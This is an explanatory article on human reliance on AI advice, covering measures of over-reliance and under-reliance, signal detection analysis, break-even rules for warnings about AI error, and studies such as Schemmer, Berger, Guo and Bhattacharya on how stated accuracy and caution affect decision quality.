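# Awareness of AI error and the willingness to follow accurate AI advice

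## Accepting and rejecting AI advice: the basic ideas

AI systems now advise people on many kinds of decisions. Doctors receive suggested diagnoses, lenders get estimates of whether an applicant will repay, and readers see ratings of whether a headline is true. In most cases, a person makes the final decision. The AI's advice is often better than the person's own judgment, but it is sometimes wrong, and the person usually cannot be sure whether it is right when deciding. Psychologists, computer scientists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) investigate how people respond to such advice, and what changes when they become more aware that the AI can make mistakes.

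Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram and finds nothing suspicious, but software marks a possible tumour in the same image. The radiologist can accept the advice and call the patient back for more tests, or reject it and report the scan as clear, and either choice may turn out well or badly.

| | The AI's advice is right (there is a tumour) | The AI's advice is wrong (there is no tumour) |
|---|---|---|
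| The radiologist accepts it | Appropriate reliance: the patient gets the tests they need | Over-reliance: a healthy patient goes through needless tests |
| The radiologist rejects it | Under-reliance: the tumour goes unnoticed | Appropriate reliance: a healthy patient goes home |

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is better than one's own judgment and rejecting it when it is not. The medical consequences can also be the reverse of those in the table. If the radiologist sees a tumour and the software does not, over-reliance leaves the cancer untreated.

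No simple rule settles whom to believe when a person and an AI disagree. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a preliminary study from Singapore, consultant radiologists disagreed with the AI in 319 readings. The AI was right in 174 of them and the consultant in 145, so a consultant who always deferred to the AI would have been right only slightly more often than one who never did. For junior residents, the least experienced readers, the AI was right in 560 of 838 disagreements.

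What a person does in such a case depends partly on perceived error risk, which is how likely the person thinks the AI's advice is to be wrong and how serious they think an error would be. An error can seem unlikely but serious. A radiologist may believe that the software errs only once in twenty scans and still hesitate to accept its all-clear, because a missed cancer can kill. Perceived error risk is a belief, so it may differ greatly from the system's true error rate. A warning label or one memorable mistake can raise it without any change in the software.

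### Trust and reliance

Researchers were studying these two errors before modern AI existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation, such as systems that land aircraft. They called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". In their account, misuse leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Most of the alarms are then false, and operators learn to disregard them. Later researchers named the corresponding tendencies in people. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person.

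*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as central to explaining why people accept or reject automation. Some of its examples are accidents in which people relied too much on automation. Pilots failed to take over from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

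Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and that person could lose something. Reliance is an observable act. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, such as reliance, if circumstances allow. Perceived error risk is a belief, so it belongs at the start of this sequence. Any step in the sequence can fail. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and a client may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because nothing better is on offer.

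Asking people how much they trust an AI system is a weak substitute for observing whether they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

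Lee and See also distinguished two ways trust can fit a system. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in what the system can do. If a doctor expects a diagnostic system to be right nine times in ten, and it is, the doctor's trust is well calibrated. But if the doctor trusts it equally on sharp images and on blurred ones, where it usually fails, that trust has poor resolution, and being well calibrated doesn't help the doctor choose which advice to reject.

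### Answer, advice, answer

A person who agrees with an AI has not necessarily relied on it, since both can reach the same answer independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion from the AI made the matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, while physicians from whom the researchers hid the AI's suggestions made the matching error in 19 of 47. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Counting all 29 matching errors as over-reliance would attribute to the AI many mistakes that the physicians would probably have made alone.

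The standard experiment deals with this by asking each participant for two answers, one before seeing the AI's advice and one after. The participant may keep or change the first answer. The researchers know the correct answer. The design comes from research on human advice, where it is called the judge–advisor system, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor only recommends.

Observers can learn about a participant's reliance on AI advice only when the participant's first answer differs from the advice. If the participant answers "tumour", the AI advises "tumour" and the participant answers "tumour" again, an observer cannot tell whether the advice mattered. When the first answer and the advice differ, the participant has to choose between them, and the second answer shows which one they chose.

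Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this into a measure that keeps the two errors apart. It amounts to two rates:

- Acceptance of right advice (H) is the share of cases in which a person who first disagreed with correct AI advice adopts it. Under-reliance is the remainder, 1 − H.
- Acceptance of wrong advice (F) is the share of cases in which a person who first disagreed with incorrect AI advice adopts it. This is the rate of over-reliance.

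Schemmer and colleagues call H relative AI reliance. Their other measure, relative self-reliance, equals 1 − F when a task has only two possible answers. A person who always followed good advice and never followed bad advice would have an H of 100% and an F of 0%.

The gap between H and F shows discrimination, a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong advice. General caution is a person's overall readiness to reject advice, whatever its quality. In signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, this readiness is called the response criterion. A more cautious person has a lower H and a lower F, so looking at only one rate makes it easy to mistake caution for discrimination.

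Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong, by design, on half of the reviews. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict rejected 72% of the wrong advice they had first disagreed with, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants also rejected 70% of the right advice. With H at 30% and F at 28%, they hardly told right advice from wrong and mostly kept their own answers. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict, had an H of 39% and an F of 31%. The difference in H was at the edge of statistical significance and the difference in F was well within chance, so this is only weak evidence that the second group discriminated better.

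*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger body of data, pooled from ten datasets on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They adopted its advice in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and in 20% of those where it was wrong. They followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, but still rejected most of the advice that could have corrected them.

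These rates vary a great deal with the setting. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 ear images, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 95 of them. The first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. The clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and it was correct in 379. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of those ended in a correct diagnosis. Because the task had three possible answers, the AI and the clinician may both have been wrong in some of the remaining 71, so the counts show only that H is between 84% and 87% and F is between 25% and 33%. The clinicians took most of the good advice, but under-reliance was still more common than over-reliance, with at least 55 cases against 16.

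Yi and colleagues left three months between the two rounds, which makes it harder to tell which changes the advice caused. In 33 assessments, a clinician gave up a correct diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, which the advice can hardly explain. People change their minds for other reasons when enough time passes, so most experiments ask for the second answer straight after the advice. Even without a delay, the two-answer design makes people think before they see any advice, so they may behave differently with software that shows the advice at once.

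For numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a hospital planner expects 40 admissions tomorrow, a forecasting system predicts 60, and the planner settles on 45. The weight of advice is (45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.25, because the planner moved a quarter of the way toward the forecast. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means that they adopted it in full. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, for the same reason that initial agreement is uninformative in a yes-or-no task. The weight of advice also doesn't show whether the person gave the advice the right weight. The planner's 0.25 would be too low if 58 patients arrived and too high if 41 did. To measure discrimination, researchers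 have to compare the weight people give to good advice with the weight they give to bad advice.

### Where the measures disagree

The field has not settled on one way of counting. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) already noted that researchers had no well-defined notion of appropriate reliance, and the problem persists. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it by people's behaviour. Ten used the older approach, which compares the advice with the final answer and takes no account of the first. Ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used a scheme called technology dominance, by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which asks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had earlier set the three approaches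 side by side, and the same behaviour gets quite different labels:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Older approach | Schemmer and colleagues | Technology dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
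| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

The first and last rows matter most in practice. Under the older approach, a person who makes the same mistake as the AI has over-relied, even if the advice changed nothing, and a person who gets an easy question right alongside the AI has relied appropriately. These scores therefore depend on the difficulty of the task as well as on how people treat advice. The second row is mainly a source of confusion for readers, since "over-reliance" there describes a person who corrected an error by following good advice.

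The technology dominance scheme also uses unexpected thresholds. Its measure of automation bias divides the chance that people abandon a right answer for wrong advice by the chance that they keep it. A ratio above 1 counts as a harmful influence, which requires people to give up their right answers more than half the time. The participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study gave way to wrong advice in 28% of cases, which would be well below that threshold.

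An overall score can hide what has changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The higher score was therefore not evidence that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

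The count of errors depends on who decides the right answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports over-reliance of 15.6% when the researchers scored responses to 50 medical images against the original labels, and 7.8% when they scored only the 27 unambiguous images against an independent radiologist's reading. Excluding the ambiguous images explains part of the drop. Among the remaining 27, the new labels changed 101 cases from over-reliance to appropriate reliance and 51 the other way.

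Researchers also disagree about the standard for appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, which neither of their groups did. They add that if an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could notice, the best policy is to always follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. Someone who follows a very accurate system for this reason will accept some wrong advice but will still have decided sensibly, which matters for any count of over-reliance.

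Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) as a separate measure, but only 8 reported under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). This is the most serious gap for judging attempts to make people more critical, because a design that reduces acceptance of wrong advice can look successful in a study that doesn't measure how much correct advice people reject. Twenty of the experiments used participants without special expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not hold for professionals using real tools.

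Learning that an AI can be wrong gives people a reason to reject more of its advice, but it does not tell them which advice to reject. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models, that knowing they produce confident falsehoods is not the same as catching one in one's own work under time pressure. Awareness alone may lower acceptance of both wrong advice (F) and correct advice (H). A design succeeds outright if it lowers F and leaves H unchanged.

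## When more caution improves decisions and when it harms them

Whether more caution improves people's decisions depends on how much it lowers H and F, and on how often the AI is right when people disagree with it.

### Discrimination and caution

Signal detection theory describes how an observer looks for something, such as a tumour or a cyberattack, in ambiguous evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who watch for an AI's faulty outputs. Berger and colleagues built on that paper and applied the theory to advice, with correct advice as the thing to detect.

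Suppose a radiologist's first reading conflicts with the software's on a few hundred scans. Each time, the radiologist judges how plausible the software's answer is from the image, the patient's history and past experience with the software. Correct answers look more plausible on average, but some wrong answers look more plausible than some correct ones. The radiologist accepts the answers that look plausible enough and rejects the rest.

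Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of right advice and that of wrong advice, in standard deviations. General caution, written c, is the position of the radiologist's cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. Nobody can observe plausibility directly, but researchers can work out both numbers from the acceptance rates for right advice (H) and wrong advice (F):

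d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. When d′ is 0, H equals F, and the person accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. The value of c is positive when the person leans towards rejecting advice and negative when they lean towards accepting it.

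When a radiologist becomes more cautious, the cutoff rises and H and F both fall, but d′ does not change. Getting better at spotting the software's mistakes increases the distance between the two averages, so H rises without an equivalent rise in F, or F falls without an equivalent fall in H.

In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, H was 34% and F was 20%, which gives d′ = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43 and c = 0.63. This d′ is low. Given one piece of right advice and one of wrong advice, a person with that much discrimination would find the right one more plausible about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment who saw only the AI's verdict were about as cautious (c = 0.55) but had almost no discrimination (d′ = 0.06).

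How well people can tell accurate AI advice from inaccurate advice depends on the task as much as on the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, makes effective oversight depend on both how detectable the errors are and how well the overseer can identify them. Several other recent works also consider the two together. A careful reader can catch an invented quotation by opening the source, but may have no way to catch a wrong forecast before the event.

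The formulas assume that right advice varies in plausibility as much as wrong advice does. When it doesn't, a change in caution alone can look like a small change in d′.

### From acceptance rates to accuracy

Berger and colleagues turn the two rates into a prediction of how often people with AI advice end up right. With p<sub>H</sub> for the person's accuracy alone and p<sub>AI</sub> for the AI's:

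accuracy = p<sub>H</sub> p<sub>AI</sub> + p<sub>H</sub> (1 − p<sub>AI</sub>)(1 − F) + (1 − p<sub>H</sub>) p<sub>AI</sub> H

The term p<sub>H</sub> p<sub>AI</sub> covers cases where both are right at the start, so the person has no reason to change. The middle term covers cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. The person then stays right only by rejecting the advice, which happens with probability 1 − F. The last term covers cases where the person is wrong and the AI is right, and the person reaches the right answer only by accepting the advice, which happens with probability H. If both are wrong on a two-option task, they have chosen the same wrong answer and the mistake goes uncorrected.

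In the pooled data, the AI was right in 77% of cases. Out of every 100 cases, people disagreed with the AI in about 34, and it was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. They agreed with it in the other 66 or so, where it was right in about 56 and wrong in about 10.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases in 100 | Share the person gets right | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 56 | all | 56 |
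| right | wrong | 13 | 80% (rejects the advice) | 10.4 |
| wrong | right | 21 | 34% (accepts the advice) | 7.1 |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | none | 0 |

People were right in about 69 cases before the AI's advice and in 73 or 74 after it. The advice helped, but the AI alone would have been right in 77.

The whole difference comes from the 34 disagreements. People were right in about 17.5 of them. They would have been right in 21 if they had always followed the AI, and in 13 if they had never followed it. They rejected right advice in about 13.9 cases (under-reliance) and accepted wrong advice in about 2.6 (over-reliance). If they had rejected all wrong advice and accepted right advice as often as before, they would have been right in 20.1 cases, still fewer than if they had always followed the AI.

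These are averages over very different tasks, with AI accuracy ranging from 52% on news headlines to 87% on fake hotel reviews. In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer the acceptance rates by comparing groups. Their equation also assumes that human and AI errors are unrelated. In the pooled counts they are related, because some cases are hard for both. People were right in 73% of the cases that the AI got right (56 of 77) but in only 57% of those it got wrong (13 of 23). The equation would therefore predict about 40 disagreements in 100 cases, when there were actually 34. Even so, it did well at its intended task, correctly predicting in 37 of 41 comparisons whether people with AI advice would do better or worse than a rival scheme in which a second person settles disagreements.

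An intervention can change how people respond to AI advice without changing their overall accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) compared three versions of an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. Participants overrode fewer of its wrong recommendations when it also showed predicted outcomes, but gains elsewhere offset this loss, and accuracy in the three conditions was 65.9%, 65.5% and 66.9%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally for reporting d′ and c separately, because two designs can produce the same accuracy even when one has changed how much evidence people demand.

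### The break-even rule

Suppose a warning label makes people more cautious without helping them tell right advice from wrong. H falls from 34% to 25% and F from 20% to 13%, which raises c from 0.63 to 0.90 and leaves d′ almost unchanged (0.43 and 0.45). The warning is invented, and the calculations that follow are an illustration, not a finding of Berger and colleagues.

In the 34 disagreements, people who had been warned would accept 5.3 of the 21 correct recommendations and reject 11.3 of the 13 wrong ones. The warning would cut over-reliance by a third, but people would be right in about 16.6 cases, down from 17.5.

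Now swap the numbers, so that the AI is right in 13 of the disagreements and wrong in 21. Without the warning people would be right in 21.2 cases, and with it in 21.5. The same change in behaviour has become slightly helpful. Holding discrimination at its pooled level and varying only caution gives the wider picture:

| Caution (c) | H | F | Right in 34, if the AI is right in 21 | Right in 34, if the AI is right in 13 |
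|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.12 (accepts most advice) | 91% | 82% | 21.5 | 15.7 |
| 0 (neutral) | 58% | 42% | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| 0.63 (pooled data) | 34% | 20% | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| 0.90 (after the warning) | 25% | 13% | 16.6 | 21.5 |

The top row shows the best result that anyone with this much ability to tell good advice from bad could achieve with the more accurate AI. It is only half a case better than accepting all of the advice. Because people at this level gain so little from judging the advice themselves, they would do best to accept nearly all of it.

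A general rule follows from the same sums. On a two-option task, the number of disagreements a person gets right is the number where the AI is right, times H, plus the number where it is wrong, times 1 − F. Caution reduces the first quantity through H and increases the second through F, so it pays only if

(disagreements where the AI is wrong) × (fall in F) > (disagreements where the AI is right) × (fall in H)

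For the invented warning, the left side is 13 × 0.07, or 0.9, and the right side is 21 × 0.09, or 1.9. To break even, a warning in this setting would have to lower F by about 1.6 points for every point it lowered H. With three or more options the rule is only approximate, because a person who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong option.

Whether more caution helps depends on who is right when the person and the AI disagree, and even a very accurate AI can be wrong in most of those cases. On any two-option task, the AI is right in more disagreements than the person exactly when it is more accurate overall, since cases where both are right or both are wrong don't affect the comparison. In Berger and colleagues' hotel-review dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. If their errors are unrelated, the AI would be right in about 43 disagreements per 100 reviews and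 wrong in 7. Caution would then help only if it lowered the rate of following wrong advice by more than six times as much as the rate of following correct advice. In their book-review dataset, where people had to say whether a review was positive, the AI was right 84% of the time and people 88%. On the same assumption, the AI would be right in about 10 disagreements per 100 reviews and wrong in 14, so a warning that lowered both rates equally would help.

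Berger and colleagues conclude that people judging hotel reviews would have made better decisions simply by taking more advice. On book reviews, people's caution was already close to neutral, and they could have improved substantially only by getting much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

People don't seem to adjust their caution in this way on their own. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in caution between strong and weak performers, although the weak ones had more to gain from accepting advice. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) ran two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. Their behaviour mostly matched a model of ideal use, but people who were poor at the task relied too little on systems that were much better than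 they were.

### When one error costs more

So far every mistake has counted the same. If accepting wrong advice does more damage than rejecting right advice, each side of the rule has to carry its own cost:

(disagreements where the AI is wrong) × (fall in F) × (cost of accepting wrong advice) > (disagreements where the AI is right) × (fall in H) × (cost of rejecting right advice)

The invented warning would then pay once accepting wrong advice cost a little over twice as much as rejecting right advice.

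Signal detection theory also gives the best cutoff for any pair of costs. Douer and Meyer set out the standard formula, and Peh and colleagues use a version of it for checking AI-assisted work, in which the thing to detect is an AI error, so that their hits and false alarms are the reverse of those used here. For advice, and counting only the costs of errors, it comes to

β* = (disagreements where the AI is wrong ÷ disagreements where it is right) × (cost of accepting wrong advice ÷ cost of rejecting right advice)

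A person should accept advice when their impression of it is at least β* times as typical of right advice as of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, the pooled counts give a β* of 13 ÷ 21, or 0.62. People should then accept even advice that looks somewhat more like the AI's mistakes than its successes, because the successes are more common. If accepting wrong advice were five times as bad as rejecting right advice, β* would be 3.1, and people should accept only advice that shows strong signs of being right.

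People in the pooled data behaved as if β were about 1.3, which would have been the best level for someone who thought following bad advice was about twice as harmful as ignoring good advice. Their reluctance was therefore a mistake if the aim was to get the most answers right, which is how the experiments scored them, but it might be reasonable in a job where people get more blame for a machine's error than for their own. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, similarly describe over-reliance as a cutoff too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

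Which error is more harmful can also change from one piece of advice to the next. When software marks a possible tumour that the radiologist missed, rejecting correct advice may lead to the patient's death, while accepting wrong advice leads to needless tests. When the software clears a scan that the radiologist found suspicious, accepting wrong advice is the more harmful error. A general warning that the software makes mistakes pushes the radiologist towards rejecting both kinds of advice, which makes the more harmful error less likely in the second case but more likely in the first.

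### How the AI's error rate changes an experiment's result

Many experiments use an AI that is wrong far more often than any system people would want to deploy. Schemmer and colleagues made theirs wrong on half the reviews. The two AI assistants in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) were right on 71% and 64% of problems. *AI Reliance & Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed three studies in which the AI was right 67%, 59% and 57% of the time.

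Researchers have a good reason for this. If an AI errs in 5% of cases and each participant sees 30 cases, the average participant meets one or two errors and may already agree with one of them. That leaves hardly any cases for estimating F. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% become common, and z is infinite at those rates. Peh and colleagues recommend combining several tasks and applying the standard correction of adding half a case to each count before calculating the rates.

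But how good caution looks also depends on the error rate chosen. In the following figures, the invented warning has the same effect on H and F throughout, and only how often the AI is wrong changes. The figures assume that people on their own are right 73% of the time where the AI is right and 57% where it is wrong, as in the pooled data.

| Trials in which the AI is wrong | Right decisions gained per 100 trials | Right decisions lost per 100 trials | Net effect of the warning |
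|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 2.3 | −2.1 |
| 23% (pooled data) | 0.9 | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |

The warning improves decisions when the AI is wrong in more than about 38% of trials, and below that rate it makes them worse. Researchers who tested it with an AI that was wrong half the time would therefore see a benefit, but a hospital that adopted it for a system with a 5% error rate would make about two fewer correct decisions in every hundred. The bottom row also applies to studies that include correct advice but report only how people handled the wrong advice.

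Readers can correct for this if a study reports both rates. They can apply the break-even rule using H and F from the experiment and the accuracy of the system they intend to use. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) illustrates why both rates are needed. It compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that plays devil's advocate, at high and low AI accuracy. The devil's advocate lowered over-reliance and raised under-reliance at both levels, as added caution does. Whether it is worth using depends on the AI's accuracy and the size of the two changes.

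The correction works only if H and F would stay the same with a more accurate system, and they may not. When a target is rare, people report it less often and miss a larger share of cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect and illustrates it with abnormal blood cells. If AI errors work the same way, people who see one in every second trial will become more suspicious than people who see one a month. An experiment full of errors would then understate how much wrong advice people accept in daily use. This is a reason for caution in practice, but it rests on an analogy with other kinds of search.

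The right amount of caution also depends on the AI's error rate on the cases people actually see, which can be far from its average. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received only the 122 test questions on which the AI had low confidence, and it was wrong on 76 of them. Someone who handles only the cases an accurate system is unsure about needs much more caution than its overall accuracy warrants.

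Small experiments can also mislead because a person may beat the AI by luck rather than judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right in 7 out of 10 cases and a person who can't tell its right advice from wrong and follows 7 of the 10 recommendations at random. On average this person gets 58% right, but has an 18% chance of beating the AI.

### Too much advice, or the wrong advice

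Appropriate reliance is usually defined by outcome, so following advice counts as appropriate if the advice turns out to be right and inappropriate if it turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) rejects this definition, mainly because people decide before they know the outcome. If a system is right in 95 of 100 similar cases and a doctor has no better information, following the system is a good decision in all 100 cases, but the usual definition counts the five in which the system is wrong as over-reliance.

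Guo and colleagues add that the definition leads researchers to contradictory conclusions. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to be using the AI too little. Yet several studies that found this pattern blamed the lost performance on people accepting wrong advice, which means using the AI too much. The definition also ignores the size of a mistake, because it treats following the AI when it and the person were about equally likely to be right the same as following it when it was very probably wrong.

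Guo and colleagues replace the usual definition with one based on a person's reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and always picks the one more likely to be right. Over-reliance means going with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-reliance means doing so less often.

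Guo and colleagues divide lost performance into two parts by imagining a second ideal decision-maker, who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did but chooses the best cases for doing so. Reliance loss is how far this constrained ideal falls short of the unconstrained one, and it comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is how far the real person falls short of the constrained ideal, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. They express both losses as a share of what a perfect choice between the person's and the AI's answers could add to the performance of the better of the two alone.

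In the pooled figures from Berger and colleagues, for example, a decision-maker who could always tell who was right would get all 34 disagreements with the AI right by following it in 21 of them. Real people followed it in only 9.7 and got 17.5 right. If they had followed it equally often but only when it was right, they would have got 22.7 right. Of the 16.5 cases they lost, 11.3 are therefore reliance loss (following the AI too rarely) and 5.2 are discrimination loss (following it in the wrong cases). A warning would increase the reliance loss, which is already the larger of the two.

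Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, and the balance was different in each.

- **Fake hotel reviews** (Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan). The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained very little from having their answers too. People did worse than the AI alone in almost every condition. Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. Telling participants the AI's accuracy left about as much reliance loss as showing them a heatmap of influential words, but less discrimination loss.
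- **Law-school admission questions** (Gagan Bansal and colleagues). The AI was about as accurate as the participants, and together they beat either alone. The original study suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal, but this cost them very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.
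- **Predicting rearrest** (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues). Participants saw the AI's assessment either at once or after giving their own. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. Those who answered first had less reliance loss, and slightly more discrimination loss.

The law-school result is the most useful for anyone designing a warning. Participants were over-relying by either definition, but by this analysis, making them more sceptical could have recovered only a small part of the lost performance, because the amount of advice they took was already nearly right. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help people see where the AI is likely to fail. The rearrest result has a parallel in one of the studies that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, in which people classified everyday images. Asking people for their own answer first brought the amount of advice they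 followed closer to the ideal, but they became worse at choosing which advice to follow, and their accuracy fell.

The method is limited because it requires a person's own answer as well as the final one. It also fits choices between two answers better than numerical estimates, where people can settle in between. The ideal decision-maker is hard to define when every case is unique. In their main estimate, Guo and colleagues treat the outcomes in the data as if they were knowable from each case, which exaggerates what anyone could achieve. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a more modest ideal that had to learn from groups of similar cases.

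They also concede that a change aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other, and that discrimination loss has two possible sources. A person may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right in a given case, or how likely they are to be right themselves.

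## How people judge the risk that an AI is wrong

A person who disagrees with an AI has to judge how likely the AI is to be right and how likely they are to be right themselves. They may have read a figure for the AI's accuracy, watched it make mistakes or noticed that it fails on easy questions. They also have a sense of how confident they are in their own answer and how serious a mistake would be. All of these can change perceived error risk, though often by more or less than the facts warrant.

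### Stated accuracy

Telling people how accurate an AI is can stop them from following a bad one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 people transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each participant read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and chose which of the two guesses to submit. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

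The AI's guesses came from the language model GPT-4, but the researchers selected the transcripts so that it was right on one, two or three of the five. They told about half of the participants this accuracy rate and told the others nothing about the AI's quality.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess: accuracy hidden | Switched to the AI's guess: accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy: hidden | Change in participants' accuracy: disclosed |
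|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

The switching rates are calculated over all transcripts, including those on which the participant and the AI agreed, so they are not H or F. But the weakest adviser got four of its five guesses wrong, so most of the switches that disclosure prevented were probably to wrong answers.

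Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy followed all three advisers about equally often. Advice from the weakest made them less accurate than they were unaided, while advice from the strongest made them more accurate. Disclosing the AI's accuracy reduced how often participants switched to the weakest adviser's answer by about a third, and they no longer did worse than they did unaided. Disclosure made no clear difference to how people used the strongest adviser. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this pattern to participants' expectations. Whichever adviser they had, participants expected it, on average, to get about three in five transcripts right. The disclosed accuracy was therefore lower than they expected for the two weaker advisers and close to what they expected for the strongest.

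The evidence that disclosure changed participants' behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it protected their accuracy. Participants with the weakest adviser ended up about equally accurate whether they knew its quality (25%) or not (26%). Those who didn't know had fallen from about 31%, while those who knew had stayed at about 25%. Bhattacharya and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the starting points, so some of the apparent benefit of disclosure may be due to chance.

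A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" gives people a reason to reject more advice from every system. But telling people one system's true error rate moves their beliefs towards that rate, so it makes them more cautious only if they had underestimated it. If a general warning had also cut switching to the strongest adviser by a third, participants would have lost perhaps a third of their ten-point gain.

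An accuracy figure can help people decide how cautious to be with each system overall, but not which answers to reject. These participants also had unusually good information, because the figure described the transcripts in front of them, whereas a product's published accuracy is an average over other cases. On average, participants had not underestimated the AI, so the experiment can't show whether learning that an AI is more accurate than they expected would make people accept more of its correct advice (H).

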